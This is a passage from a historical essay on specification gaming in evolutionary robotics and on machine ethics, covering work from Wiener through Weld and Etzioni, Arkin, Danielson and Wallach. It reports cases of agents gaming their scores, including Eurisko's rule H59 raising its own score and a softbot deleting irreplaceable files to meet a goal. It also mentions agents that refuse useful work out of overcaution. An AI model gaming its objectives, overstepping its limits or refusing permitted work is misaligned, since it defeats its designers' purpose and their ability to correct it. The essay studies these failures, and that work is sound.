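Mouret and colleagues had the algorithm estimate where the simulator was reliable. Their robot had four legs and eight motorised joints, and two numbers controlled its gait, one for the posture of the legs and one for how widely they swung. Fitness was the distance the robot covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best controllers in simulation averaged 1,294 mm there but 411 mm on the real robot. The standard deviation on the real robot was 425 mm, so some controllers transferred tolerably and others hardly moved.

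With only two numbers to vary, the researchers could map the whole range of gaits. They ran 5,500 tests in simulation and 5,500 on the robot. The simulated map had four main peaks, and the real one had a single important peak that partly overlapped one of the four. Where the two overlapped, the simulator was accurate and the gaits were good. An algorithm that climbed one of the other peaks would find a gait that worked only in the simulator.

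The transferability approach steers the search towards the overlap by giving it two objectives:

maximise { fitness(*x*) in simulation, estimated transferability(*x*) }

A controller's transferability is how closely its behaviour in simulation matches its behaviour on the real robot. Researchers cannot test every controller on the robot, so the algorithm estimates transferability from a few tests. Every 20 generations, it picks the controller that differs most from the rest of the population, and the researchers run it on the robot and compare its path with the simulated one. The algorithm uses these results to estimate the transferability of each untested controller, giving more weight to tested controllers that behaved similarly in simulation. At the end, the researchers take the fastest controller whose estimated transferability is above a set threshold. The algorithm needs speed as an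 objective alongside transferability because a robot that falls over the same way in simulation and in reality has perfect transferability.

Predicting where a simulator fails can be much easier than predicting how a robot will move, which would amount to building another simulator. Mouret and colleagues mention simulated robots that bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, which a simple height limit would identify. A frequency limit would rule out very fast gaits and would also have caught Sims's twitching swimmers.

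After 200 generations and about ten tests on the real robot, the method produced controllers that covered nearly the same distance in simulation and in reality. On the real robot, they went farther than controllers from any of the alternatives, including one that evolved them entirely on the robot using 20 tests. They fell short of the roughly 1,500 mm that the best gaits reached in simulation or in reality. The problem was easy and had many good solutions, but the researchers report similar results on a second task modelled on Jakobi's T-maze.

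Testing on a real robot exposes errors in the simulator but not a badly chosen score. A robot built like Sims's tall creatures would topple over instead of walking, just as they did in simulation, so the test would show an excellent match between simulation and reality.

### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, addressed misleading fitness scores by removing the score from selection. They were concerned with deception, where a fitness function leads the search into a dead end because the steps towards a real solution score lower than what the search has already found. In their example, a score for walking may reward the robot that falls the farthest, and improving the fall does not lead to walking.

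Novelty search selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. The designer chooses a description of behaviour and a way to measure the distance between two behaviours. The novelty of a candidate *x* is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μ*k*, among the current population and an archive of past discoveries:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μ*i*)

A robot that falls on its face scores almost nothing if many others have already done so, because its behaviour is so similar to theirs. Once the search has found the easy ways of falling, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

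Lehman and Stanley tested this with simulated robots in a maze whose dead ends ran close to the goal. The ordinary fitness function rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, and novelty search rewarded them for finishing where few others had. Each method got 40 runs of up to 250,000 evaluations. Novelty search solved the maze in 39 runs. The fitness function solved it in 3, no better than selecting parents at random, which solved it in 4.

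This advantage depended on the maze being closed. When the researchers removed two of its outer walls, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and the fitness function succeeded in 2. Robots could now finish somewhere new by wandering off in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the maze.

A simulator bug can also offer easy novelty. If a fault in the collision code let a robot pass through a wall, the robot would finish somewhere new and earn a high score for it. The method also still needs a specification, because someone has to check whether a robot has reached the goal to know when to stop, and a robot that had come through the wall would pass that check. Simulator problems therefore need their own solution, and *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) combines a search for many different walking gaits at once with the transferability approach.

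### Inspecting, patching and rerunning

All these methods supplemented a simpler routine that researchers had followed since Eurisko. They looked at the winner, worked out how it had got its score, changed the scoring or the simulator, and ran the search again. With Jakobi's simulators, a new run after a failed attempt took between four and twelve hours.

The routine relies on someone recognising a cheat on sight. Jakobi counted a transfer as successful if the robot reliably did its task in reality, and allowed that this judgement could be somewhat subjective. It is easy in a T-maze, where anyone can see which way the robot turns. An agent working among people may do harm that shows up much later or where nobody is looking. It will also meet situations that its designers never tested. Pinville, Koos and colleagues note in *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics* that researchers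 usually assess controllers in one or a few environments, which does not guarantee how they will perform in others.

Designers can repair an exploited test only if they, and not the agent, control it. The Khepera robot could not alter the program that scored it, but Lenat had to stop Eurisko's rules from changing part of the program's code. Designers can also correct an agent after release if they can stop it and replace its controller, but this changes only its later behavior.

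Running the search again is a reasonable remedy only while failures are harmless, an assumption that is weakest outside the laboratory. A researcher can pick up a four-legged robot that falls over, but if a package-carrying robot knocks someone off a bridge, a better fitness function can't undo the harm. The transferability approach has the same problem because it relies on testing doubtful controllers on the real robot to find where the simulator is wrong. The four-legged robot required about ten such tests.

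## Machine ethics designs agents that follow moral rules, 1991 to 2011

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Long before anyone evolved a robot controller, he worried about machines that make mistakes too fast for people to correct. In his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he argued that learning machines can go beyond their designers' limitations and so become both effective and dangerous.

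### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener thought that armies might use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a push-button war. Programmers could not train such a machine on real push-button wars, so they would have to use a war game with rules for deciding who wins. If those rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine could learn a policy that won on points but destroyed the country. Similarly, a bottle factory set to maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner by making unsaleable bottles before the owner realised that production should have stopped. Wiener compared these machines to the magic in old stories, which grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", by W. W. Jacobs, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son.

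The bottle count and the war-game points both work like a fitness function that leaves out part of the goal. Wiener was most concerned about such errors when a machine acts too fast for people to step in. People normally control a machine by watching it and correcting it, but it may carry out its strategy before they understand what it is doing. In that case, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure they have given the machine the purpose they really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

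Wiener had no recorded case of a machine doing this, and his examples of misplaced purpose are hypothetical or come from fiction. The main real machine in the article is a checkers (draughts) program that learned from past games how much weight to give factors such as the number and mobility of its pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer. Its tactics were unforeseen, but it won, as its programmer wanted.

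That programmer was Arthur Samuel of IBM, who published a refutation in *Science* four months later. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He held that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

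Samuel's argument is a reasonable answer to the fear that machines will develop wills of their own. Wiener had invited that answer by taking seriously the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would come to dominate people. But the argument does not address the example of the bottle factory, which could bankrupt its owner without having a will. Eurisko's rule H59 likewise defeated Lenat's purpose by raising its own score, even though it was following code that he had written or that his code had produced. The problem starts with what Samuel called "subsidiary intentions", because a program can derive them correctly from a badly stated goal.

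Two decades later, Samuel (1981) still judged Wiener's fears largely unjustified. In comments for Pesi Masani, who was editing Wiener's collected works, he described Wiener's later attitude as an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. Lenat's article about H59 appeared two years after these comments.

### What machine ethics kept

Computer ethicists came to regard Wiener as a founder of their field. In *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, Bynum credits him with realising that feedback systems and electronic computers together would have enormous social and ethical implications, and with writing and lecturing about them soon after the Second World War. His warning about purposes is only one part of that legacy.

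Two central texts of machine ethics, the 2006 article by Allen and colleagues and Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), do not cite Wiener. Allen and colleagues shared his concern about unpredictability. They noted that hundreds of engineers may contribute separate parts to a machine, so nobody fully understands how it will respond to a new situation. They proposed giving the machine "ethical subroutines" to assess its own options, whereas Wiener proposed checking the machine's purpose before switching it on. An agent with ethical subroutines also needs that check, because its designers have to specify what the subroutines should count as acceptable.

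Wiener had also compared intelligent machines to slaves whose owners want them to be both clever and obedient, a combination he considered contradictory. James Gips made the same comparison in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, an early machine ethics paper first presented at a workshop in 1991. He rejected the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as "laws for slaves". The laws require a robot not to harm people or let them come to harm, to obey orders that don't conflict with this, and to protect itself when doing so doesn't conflict with the other two laws. Gips wanted robots to behave more like equals, and looked to moral philosophy for an alternative.

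One option was consequentialism, which judges an action by its results. Gips wrote the value of a situation as a weighted sum,

Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is how well things go for person *i* and *w*ᵢ is how much that person counts. A utilitarian gives everyone the same weight, and an egoist gives weight only to himself. Gips used the formula to compare moral theories, which differ in their weights. A robot that chose its actions by this formula would also need some way of measuring each *p*ᵢ, and then the sum would be a score like any other. If the robot measured happiness by counting smiles, for example, it could raise the total by making people smile when they were miserable. Gips's other option was deontology, which judges actions by duties or rules.

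Others started from Asimov's laws. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), Roger Clarke concluded from Asimov's plots that no set of rules can reliably constrain a robot. Two computer scientists at the University of Washington tried to turn the First Law into working code.

### Weld and Etzioni's file-deleting softbot

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) starts with two imagined failures. A construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. A softbot, a program that acts as a user's agent on a computer, has to reduce disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

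Both machines achieve the stated goal in a way that their users would never have accepted. This is specification gaming, described in terms of rules and laws. The softbot is a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted effects include the goal, and it accepts the first one it finds. Neither machine involves evolution or learning.

Weld and Etzioni added two kinds of constraint. The stronger, called dont-disturb, names conditions that the agent must never make false. To protect files that have no backup, a user could write

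dont-disturb(written.to.tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or", so the condition holds for any *f* that either has a copy on tape or still exists as a file. A plan of *n* steps satisfies a constraint on condition *C* if, for every *f* and every step *j* from 1 to *n*,

if *C* is true of *f* in *W*₀, then *C* is true of *f* in *W*ⱼ

where *W*₀ describes the world before the plan starts and *W*ⱼ describes it after step *j*. The agent therefore need not repair damage that was there already, but it must not add any.

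Whenever the planner considers an action that would violate a constraint, it has four options:

1. It can go ahead if the action's harmful effect is already true at the start.
2. If the harm follows only in certain circumstances, it can first make sure that those circumstances don't hold.
3. It can satisfy the constraint in another way.
4. It can reject the action and look for a different one.

Suppose a plan includes deleting paper.tex, a file with no backup. The first option fails because the file exists, and the second fails because deletion always removes it. The planner can still use the third option, copying the file to tape before deleting it, or find another way to free space. If the softbot can free enough space only by deleting valuable files, it should refuse the order.

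The weaker constraint, restore, requires the agent to tidy up when it has finished, for example by recompressing any files it had to uncompress. A direct order overrides restore but not dont-disturb.

The planner stops at the first acceptable plan instead of optimising. Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a utility function, which would rank every outcome, but planning would then become a search for the best plan, and in the worst case the agent would have to examine every plan. Because it does not search for the best plan, the planner is also under less pressure to find loopholes than an evolving population, although the softbot shows that it can still find one by accident.

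They discussed several remaining gaps. A planner told to use as few resources as possible would again have to compare many plans. They also considered the second half of Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to let people come to harm. This well-meant rule could have a perverse result, because an agent with incomplete information might refuse useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers it could prevent.

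They thought the most important open question was how to manage without two simplifying assumptions: that the agent knows everything relevant about the world, and that nothing changes unless the agent changes it. They also assumed that every action has exactly its predicted effects. The evolved exploits show why such assumptions matter. With a planner, Sims could have forbidden falling over once he had thought of it. Feldt's brake controllers would have satisfied a constraint against putting stress on the pilot, because the simulator recorded the stress as zero.

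Sensors can cause the same kind of error. CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* describes a researcher who told the press that a robot obeyed the First Law because it could avoid people. The robot actually avoided heat sources, so it would presumably also have avoided radiators and been less reliable at avoiding people in well-insulated clothing.

A 2009 volume on safety in multi-agent systems reprinted Weld and Etzioni's article, but neither Allen and colleagues nor Floridi and Sanders cite it.

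### Tests and definitions of a moral machine

Colin Allen, the first author of the 2006 article, came to the subject from outside both ethics and engineering. Allen (2010) explains in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence* that a leading AI researcher had listed problems that philosophers could help solve, including how to make a machine behave ethically. Allen had just been invited to write for an AI journal and thought the problem was an interesting challenge.

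In 2000 Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* in such a journal. They discussed how to build a moral agent and how to test one. Alan Turing had proposed judging machine intelligence by whether an interrogator could tell a machine from a person in conversation. In the moral version, the interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one by a person and one by a machine, with all identifying details removed. The machine fails if the interrogator identifies it more often than chance.

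They saw that this might set too low a standard, since people often behave badly. Using the test to train a machine would create another problem, because the interrogator sees only descriptions. Training would favour actions that look good when described, including actions whose harm the description leaves out. The test is much less exposed to this problem when it is used once to examine a finished machine.

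Floridi and Sanders set aside whether machines have minds. They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. To assess an agent's morality, they choose observable quantities and define a threshold on them. The agent is good if all its actions stay within the threshold and evil if any action violates it. They consider this view especially informative for software, whose observables are numbers.

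Floridi and Sanders's definition depends on the designer's choice of observables much as evolution depends on a fitness function. If the observables for a hospital robot include patients' temperatures but not their pain, the robot can cause any amount of pain and still count as good. Floridi and Sanders can rightly reply that these are the wrong observables for judging a nurse, but a designer may not discover this until the robot has hurt someone.

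Allen and colleagues cite David Goldberg's 1989 textbook on genetic algorithms and the 2003 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Russell and Norvig warn that a robotic vacuum cleaner scored on the amount of dirt it collects can do best by dumping the dirt back on the floor and collecting it again. Allen and colleagues, however, treat the vacuum cleaner as a machine whose goodness is easy to specify.

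*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a 2008 reply to Floridi and Sanders, considers agents that rewrite their own programs. It mainly asks whether such an agent could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. Establishing that Lenat was responsible for Eurisko's rogue rules would not have helped him work out which part of the code to lock.

In July 2006 the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published a special issue on machine ethics, which included the article by Allen and colleagues and a classification by the philosopher James Moor. In Moor's scheme, an ethical-impact agent is any machine whose actions have moral consequences. An implicit ethical agent has safe or honest behaviour built in, and an explicit one represents ethical considerations and reasons about them. A full ethical agent would also have consciousness, intentions and free will,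 as people do. Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, in Philosophy Now, restates the scheme and gives the cash machine as an example of an implicit ethical agent, because it has to pay out the right amount. It also describes implicit unethical agents, such as a computer that sends spam after a virus has infected it.

The parcel company's scan-only robots would also fit this last category, although the cause was the company's own scoring rule rather than a virus. Moor considered explicit ethical agents more central to robot ethics, and much of the field's engineering went into building them.

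Allen and colleagues described how an engineer might approach that work, by treating ethics as additional constraints on a program and finding formulas for resolving conflicts between them. They called the result "bounded morality" and pointed out that the machine behaves inoffensively only in situations its designers anticipated when they wrote the constraints. The evolved exploits showed a similar limit, but an optimising agent tends to seek out whatever its designers failed to anticipate, whereas novel situations usually arise by chance.

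### The Andersons' medical adviser

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built some of the field's best-known systems and edited its 2011 collection, *Machine Ethics*, which reprinted Gips's essay. They argued in *Scientific American* that people will welcome care robots only if the robots' actions seem fair, correct or simply kind.

With Chris Armen, they described an adviser called MedEthEx in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006). It deals with a single dilemma, in which a patient has refused a recommended treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The three relevant duties are respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. Each option gets a whole-number score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction.

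For an illustrative case, suppose that a patient with a probably fatal infection refuses an antibiotic because of an irrational fear of medicines. The scores might be:

| Duty | Try again | Accept the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Respect autonomy | −1 | +1 |
| Avoid harm | +2 | −2 |
| Do good | +2 | −2 |

Accepting the refusal scores only +1 for autonomy because fear has distorted the patient's decision. A fully autonomous refusal would score +2.

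The Andersons used a learning program to derive the relative importance of the duties from a few cases on which ethicists agreed. The program searched for a logical rule that fitted the ethicists' verdicts. The resulting rule is to challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a serious violation of the duty to do good. Both conditions hold here, so the adviser recommends trying again.

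If the patient instead understands the risk and refuses for considered religious reasons, the autonomy score for accepting rises to +2, and the adviser recommends accepting the refusal, although the patient will probably die. A program that maximised the total score would recommend trying again, because trying again totals 3 and accepting totals −2. Under the learned rule, therefore, a large medical benefit can't outweigh a fully autonomous refusal.

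The learning program optimised the fit between its rule and the ethicists' verdicts. The Andersons worried mainly about conflicting duties, which moral philosophy had no agreed procedure for resolving. The scores could also misrepresent the patient, and the adviser has no other information about them. If a clinician mistakes fear for religious conviction, the adviser applies the rule correctly and gives the wrong advice. But the adviser chooses between two fixed options and cannot alter its inputs, so it has little opportunity for specification gaming.

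The Andersons used a similar approach in a small humanoid robot, Nao, which reminds a patient to take medicine and decides when to alert a supervisor. The robot uses a doctor's instructions and the time that has passed to estimate harm and lost benefit. If the patient accepts a pill and hides it, the robot may record the problem as solved. The Andersons' robot did not learn to cause such errors, but one that learned by trial and error to lower its estimate of harm might learn that a hidden pill lowers the estimate as much as a swallowed one.

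### Bringsjord's proofs

Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello proposed a stricter design in the same 2006 issue, in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*. Their robot would take an action only if it could prove the action was permissible under a code of ethics that people had chosen and written in formal logic. It would also have to perform obligatory actions and explain its proofs in ordinary English.

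In an example from Bringsjord and his colleagues, two robots look after two hospital patients. To save resources, one robot could switch off the first patient's life support, and the other could delay the second patient's expensive pain medication. The researchers formalised several rival codes and used software to derive what the robots would do under each. A harsh utilitarian code leads the robots to sacrifice patients, while a code closer to common sense leads them to continue both treatments.

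The whole code acts as a constraint, and the robot optimises nothing unless the code requires it. The example clearly shows the danger of choosing the wrong code. Proofs can also be slow or impossible to find, which matters for a robot that is not allowed to act without one.

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises. If the robot's premises include that the patient is comfortable because a monitor shows a normal pulse, the robot can prove that delaying the medication is permissible even while the patient is in agony. Proof ensures that the robot's decisions match its code, but not that its description of the ward is accurate.

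### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a control system for armed robots with funding from the US Army. Soldiers commit war crimes out of anger, fear or revenge, and Arkin argued that a robot with no need to protect itself might eventually follow the laws of war more reliably than human soldiers do.

The ethical governor sits between the robot's weapons and the part of the robot that proposes attacks. Arkin named it after the governor on a steam engine, which limits the engine's speed. It checks each proposal against formal constraints taken from the laws of war and the orders for the mission. The robot may fire only if no constraint forbids the attack and at least one requires it. One simulated scenario drew on an event in 2006, when American forces watched Taliban fighters gather at a funeral in Afghanistan and held their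 fire. In the simulation, the governor also withheld permission, because a constraint forbade attacks on cemeteries.

When the constraints allow an attack, the system does optimise. Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan explained in 2009 that it compares weapons, aiming patterns and firing positions to find a combination that is likely enough to destroy the target and is expected to do the least harm to civilians. Because the search minimises estimated harm, it favours options whose harm the system has underestimated, and this can happen even if none of the rules are bad.

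Suppose that each of ten possible attacks would harm two civilians, and that the system's estimates of this harm are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between one and three. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 1.2, but the chosen attack will still harm two. With a hundred options, the lowest estimate will average 1.02. A more thorough search makes the chosen attack look safer without reducing the harm, much as Mouret's evolved gaits looked faster in simulation than on the real robot.

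Arkin planned for wrong estimates. A companion component, the ethical adaptor, compares the harm the system predicted with the harm observers report after an attack. When the reported harm is worse, the adaptor raises a number that Arkin calls guilt. As guilt passes set thresholds, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. This is a safeguard against repeated error, but it takes effect only after people have been hurt, and unreported casualties do not raise the number.

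## Machine ethicists who used artificial evolution, 1992 to 2017

The Andersons, Bringsjord and Arkin wrote their agents' rules by hand or fitted them to experts' verdicts. Other machine ethicists wanted moral behaviour to evolve. Their work is a better test of whether the field ignored the evolved exploits, because they knew something about the method that had produced those exploits. Each of them also faced the question of what selection would reward, whether or not they answered it.

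### Peter Danielson's moral robots

The Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson wanted to show that self-interested agents have reason to be moral. To do so, Danielson, in *Artificial Morality* (1992), built simple programs that he called moral robots and entered them in tournaments against amoral competitors. One of the games was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With small whole numbers as payoffs, a player's score might be:

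| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 |

A player earns one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Yet two defectors get only 1 point each, while two cooperators get 2 each. According to standard game theory, rational players who meet only once cannot avoid mutual defection. Danielson's robots could avoid it because they could test one another's principles before they moved.

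Four of the possible principles show how this works. An unconditional cooperator always cooperates, and an unconditional defector never does. A conditional cooperator cooperates with any robot that will cooperate in return, an idea that Danielson took from the philosopher David Gauthier. Danielson's own favourite, the reciprocal cooperator, adds a second test. It cooperates only if the other robot would otherwise defect, so it defects against anyone who would have cooperated regardless. Each row below gives one robot's score against each of the four:

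| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The reciprocal cooperator wins because it takes 3 points from the unconditional cooperator, where the conditional cooperator settles for 2.

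The legal scholar Lothar Philipps, discussing Danielson's book, thought that genetic algorithms were the obvious next step, since rules of behaviour can split and recombine as chromosomes do. Danielson took up the idea in a 1998 chapter on "artificial morality and genetic programming". Genetic programming is an evolutionary algorithm that breeds computer programs. It stores each program as a tree of instructions and makes a child by cutting a branch from one parent and grafting it onto another. A conditional cooperator is a very small tree that cooperates if the other player will cooperate with it and defects if not. The reciprocal cooperator needs one more test, so a single graft could turn one into the other.

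Selection would then favour the graft as long as there was someone to exploit. Suppose that the four kinds of robot each start with a quarter of the population, meet at random and leave copies in proportion to their average scores. After eight generations, the unconditional cooperators and the defectors have each fallen below 1%, while about 57% of the robots are reciprocal cooperators and 42% are conditional ones. Nearly every meeting now ends in cooperation, so the robots would score almost perfectly on a test of how often they cooperate. Nobody could tell the two surviving kinds apart by watching them play each other. But if a new unconditional cooperator arrived, more than half of the population would exploit it.

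Whether this is specification gaming depends on the purpose of the score, as it did with Eurisko's fleet. Danielson's score measured how well a robot served its own interests, and the reciprocal cooperator served them best. He accepted the result. *Artificial Moral Cognition* (2017), by the philosophers Don Howard and Ioan Muntean, quotes him as holding that moral agents "must limit the class of agents with which they share cooperative benefits". An engineer who used the same tournament to breed a household robot would have a problem, because many people think taking advantage of the trusting is one of the clearer cases of wrongdoing.

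### Strategies that Axelrod and Danielson had not expected

The tournaments go back to the political scientist Robert Axelrod. The encyclopedia article *Artificial Morality* credits him with a breakthrough for asking experts to submit programs that would play the Prisoner's Dilemma against one another repeatedly. The most successful was tit-for-tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod drew advice from the results, including never to be the first to defect.

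In 1987 Axelrod published the results of using a genetic algorithm to search for strategies instead. A string of 70 genes encoded each strategy's response to every possible history of the last three moves and its assumptions at the start of a game. He scored the strategies against eight fixed opponents, chosen to represent the entries in his tournament. In 11 of 40 runs, the typical evolved strategy did substantially better than tit-for-tat. It did so by defecting on the first move, contrary to Axelrod's advice, and using the reply to identify its opponent. It then either exploited that opponent or made amends and settled into cooperation.

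Axelrod recognized that the strategies were good against those eight opponents in those proportions, but doubted that they would do well elsewhere. He also saw that in a population that could change, they would have driven out the players they exploited, on whom their success depended. This is closer to Thompson's circuit, which was tuned to a single chip, than to Feldt's brake, because the strategies earned their points legitimately, though against a narrow range of opponents. But it is a clear, published account of evolution exploiting a weakness in a test, by an author whom machine ethicists read and cited, though usually for his earlier work on how cooperation evolves.

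Danielson reported something similar in 2002, in the article *Competition among Cooperators*. He evolved agents whose willingness to cooperate depended on how cooperative their partners were, and found that reciprocity was necessary for the best outcome but did not guarantee it. Some of his models produced unstable cycles, and others produced hierarchies in which some cooperators exploited their fellow cooperators. Danielson presented these unwelcome results as findings about reciprocity, which was what he was studying, and did not add that anyone breeding moral agents by score should expect them.

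The encyclopedia article raises a related concern. It recommends artificial evolution as a way to test rival ethical theories, and later warns that simulations embed assumptions in a form that makes them hard to identify and criticise. Its concern is that human readers may believe a simulation without noticing what its author took for granted. Sims's point was that the creatures inside a simulation will also find and exploit such assumptions.

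### Hall's evolved consciences and Sullins's artificial life

In *Ethics for Machines* (2000), J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who also wrote about nanotechnology, gave the most direct answer to the question of whether people should let machines evolve a conscience. He compared moral codes to languages. People are born with a capacity to learn a code, he argued, and the codes vary and compete. A code that gets people to act against their immediate self-interest may help their society grow larger, more enviable or stronger in war, and the code then spreads.

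Hall expected this process to work for machines too. If people left the machines alone, many societies of AI systems would arise, and most would die out because their crude early ethics made them waste time fighting. The ones that happened on sound moral behaviour would eventually prosper. "Personally I don't want to wait," he wrote, and he recommended that people learn enough about their own moral sense to build one into machines.

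Hall objected to the delay and the casualties. He didn't argue that selection might settle on the wrong thing, and his theory leaves little room for that, because it equates the general good with the fitness or dynamism of a society. In the notation used earlier for reward hacking, this makes the score *S* and the worth *V* the same quantity, so no behaviour can do well on one and badly on the other. Anyone who thinks a thriving empire built on slavery was bad will want to keep *S* and *V* separate. Hall accepted that evolved codes carry some random baggage and that some codes are good and others bad, but he judged them by how well the society did.

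Hall did expect machines to find loopholes. He advised against just programming them to treat people as a special case, since machines cleverer than their makers would get round any instruction that could be reinterpreted or reprogrammed. His warning was about how a very intelligent agent would reason, but H59 and the toppling creatures found the gap in their scores without such intelligence. Hall's long reading list includes Darwin, Dawkins, Dennett, Axelrod and the biologist E. O. Wilson, but nothing on evolutionary engineering. The Andersons reprinted the essay in their 2011 collection, so it reached readers who were introduced to the field by that book.

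The philosopher John Sullins approached evolution through artificial life, the study of living systems by building them in software or biological material. In *Ethics and Artificial Life* (2005), he argued that artificial life mattered to ethics even if it proved to be only a modelling technique, because researchers could use it to model moral systems and create artificial moral agents. He was mostly interested in a bolder claim, that life is a set of computable functions that can run in any medium, and in the public dispute he expected if biologists found strong evidence for it. That dispute is about what counts as alive, so it gives readers no particular reason to ask how experimenters score the creatures, even though Sims and others had by then been publishing on scoring in the artificial life literature for a decade.

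### Pereira's populations of simple agents

The Portuguese computer scientist Luís Moniz Pereira worked on machine ethics in two ways at once, which he and Saptawijaya describe in *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics*. They used logic programming for individual agents and evolutionary game theory for groups. Logic programming is related to the rule-based methods of Bringsjord and his colleagues. In evolutionary game theory, a population of players adopts whichever strategies earn the most.

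The second method usually needs no genomes. In the models of Pereira's group, a player *A* compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen player *B* and copies *B*'s strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(π*B* − π*A*)))

where π*A* and π*B* are the two payoffs and β sets how strongly payoffs matter. If β is 1 and *B* earns two points more, *A* switches with a probability of 88%. If *B* earns two points less, the probability is 12%. The researchers add a little random change and calculate which strategies the population spends most of its time playing. Pereira and Saptawijaya report that cooperation became more common when players could recognise one another's intentions, make commitments or apologise.

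They write that these agents "simply act from a predetermined set of actions". Evolution can therefore shift the population from one listed strategy to another, but it can't produce a strategy that the modeller left out, and there is no simulated physics to exploit. Feldt's controllers triggered an overflow because the simulator had to compute a force from whatever pressure they applied, a step that a payoff table doesn't involve.

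Pereira's group included cheats in its list of strategies. In a 2013 model of commitment, a player could give up points to propose an agreement under which anyone who broke it owed compensation. One strategy, the fake committer, accepted the agreement and then defected. With the payoffs in Danielson's game above, a fake committer gets 3 points minus the compensation, while a player who keeps an agreement with another honest player gets 2, so faking is the worse choice when the compensation exceeds 1 point. In the group's later work on apology, which has the same structure, apologising must take away enough points to deter players who would apologise and keep cheating.

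This is a careful treatment of exploitation, probably the most careful in the machine ethics of the period. It studies players who exploit one another, using only tricks the modeller thought of in advance. The evolved exploits had surprised experienced researchers because nobody had anticipated them.

### Wallach and Allen on the survival of the most moral

Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach gave machine ethics much of its vocabulary and wrote about evolution several times. *Artificial Morality* (2005), by Allen, Smit and Wallach, appeared directly after Sullins's article in the same issue of *Ethics and Information Technology*. It discusses top-down, bottom-up and hybrid ways to build a moral agent, and notes that different strategies need different criteria of success.

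Five of the article's twelve references bear on evolution: Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton on cooperation, Wilson's *Sociobiology*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract*, Danielson's 1992 book, and the 1998 volume he edited, which contains his chapter on genetic programming. None describes evolved robots, circuits or virtual creatures. They are about how cooperation could have arisen among animals and people, and in most of them payoffs define success. A strategy that earns more points in one of Skyrms's bargaining games is more successful by definition, and the only open question is whether to call it just. In Sims's simulator, by contrast, the score was supposed to measure walking, and a creature could score well without walking.

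Wallach came closer to the problem in a December 2006 lecture in Florida, which he published the following year. He granted that genetic algorithms and evolutionary robotics had had some success, but found it hard to see how anyone would specify the goal for a moral version of them. He asked how you would describe "the survival of the 'most moral'". This is the right question about the fitness function, but he gave it only one sentence before moving on to machine learning.

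As in the 2006 article, the difficulty was how to state the goal, but even a stated goal can be gamed. If a researcher had answered Wallach by scoring agents by how many times they helped another agent, say by carrying bricks, selection would have favoured agents that carried ten bricks one at a time over those that carried all ten at once.

Wallach arguably went further in another remark in the lecture. He thought that computers might have a moral advantage over people because nobody need give them base motives such as greed. He added that this was a major presumption if the agents were to evolve, since "greed may be essential to evolution". Here he saw that selection can produce a trait the designer would have left out, because the agents that have it leave more copies, as with the scan-only parcel robots. But he offered this as a conjecture about evolution in general and cited no experiment,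 although several had been published.

Wallach and Allen returned to the subject in *Moral Machines* (2008), whose seventh chapter discusses artificial life and learning. They wrote that the evolutionary process would probably be "very sensitive to features beyond humans' control" (p. 104, reproduced in Weinman's *Developmental Ethics*, a reading exercise for a college course). This could almost describe Layzell's oscillators, which stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron, but Wallach and Allen's reason was that people understand too little about the conditions in which human morality evolved to be confident of recreating them.

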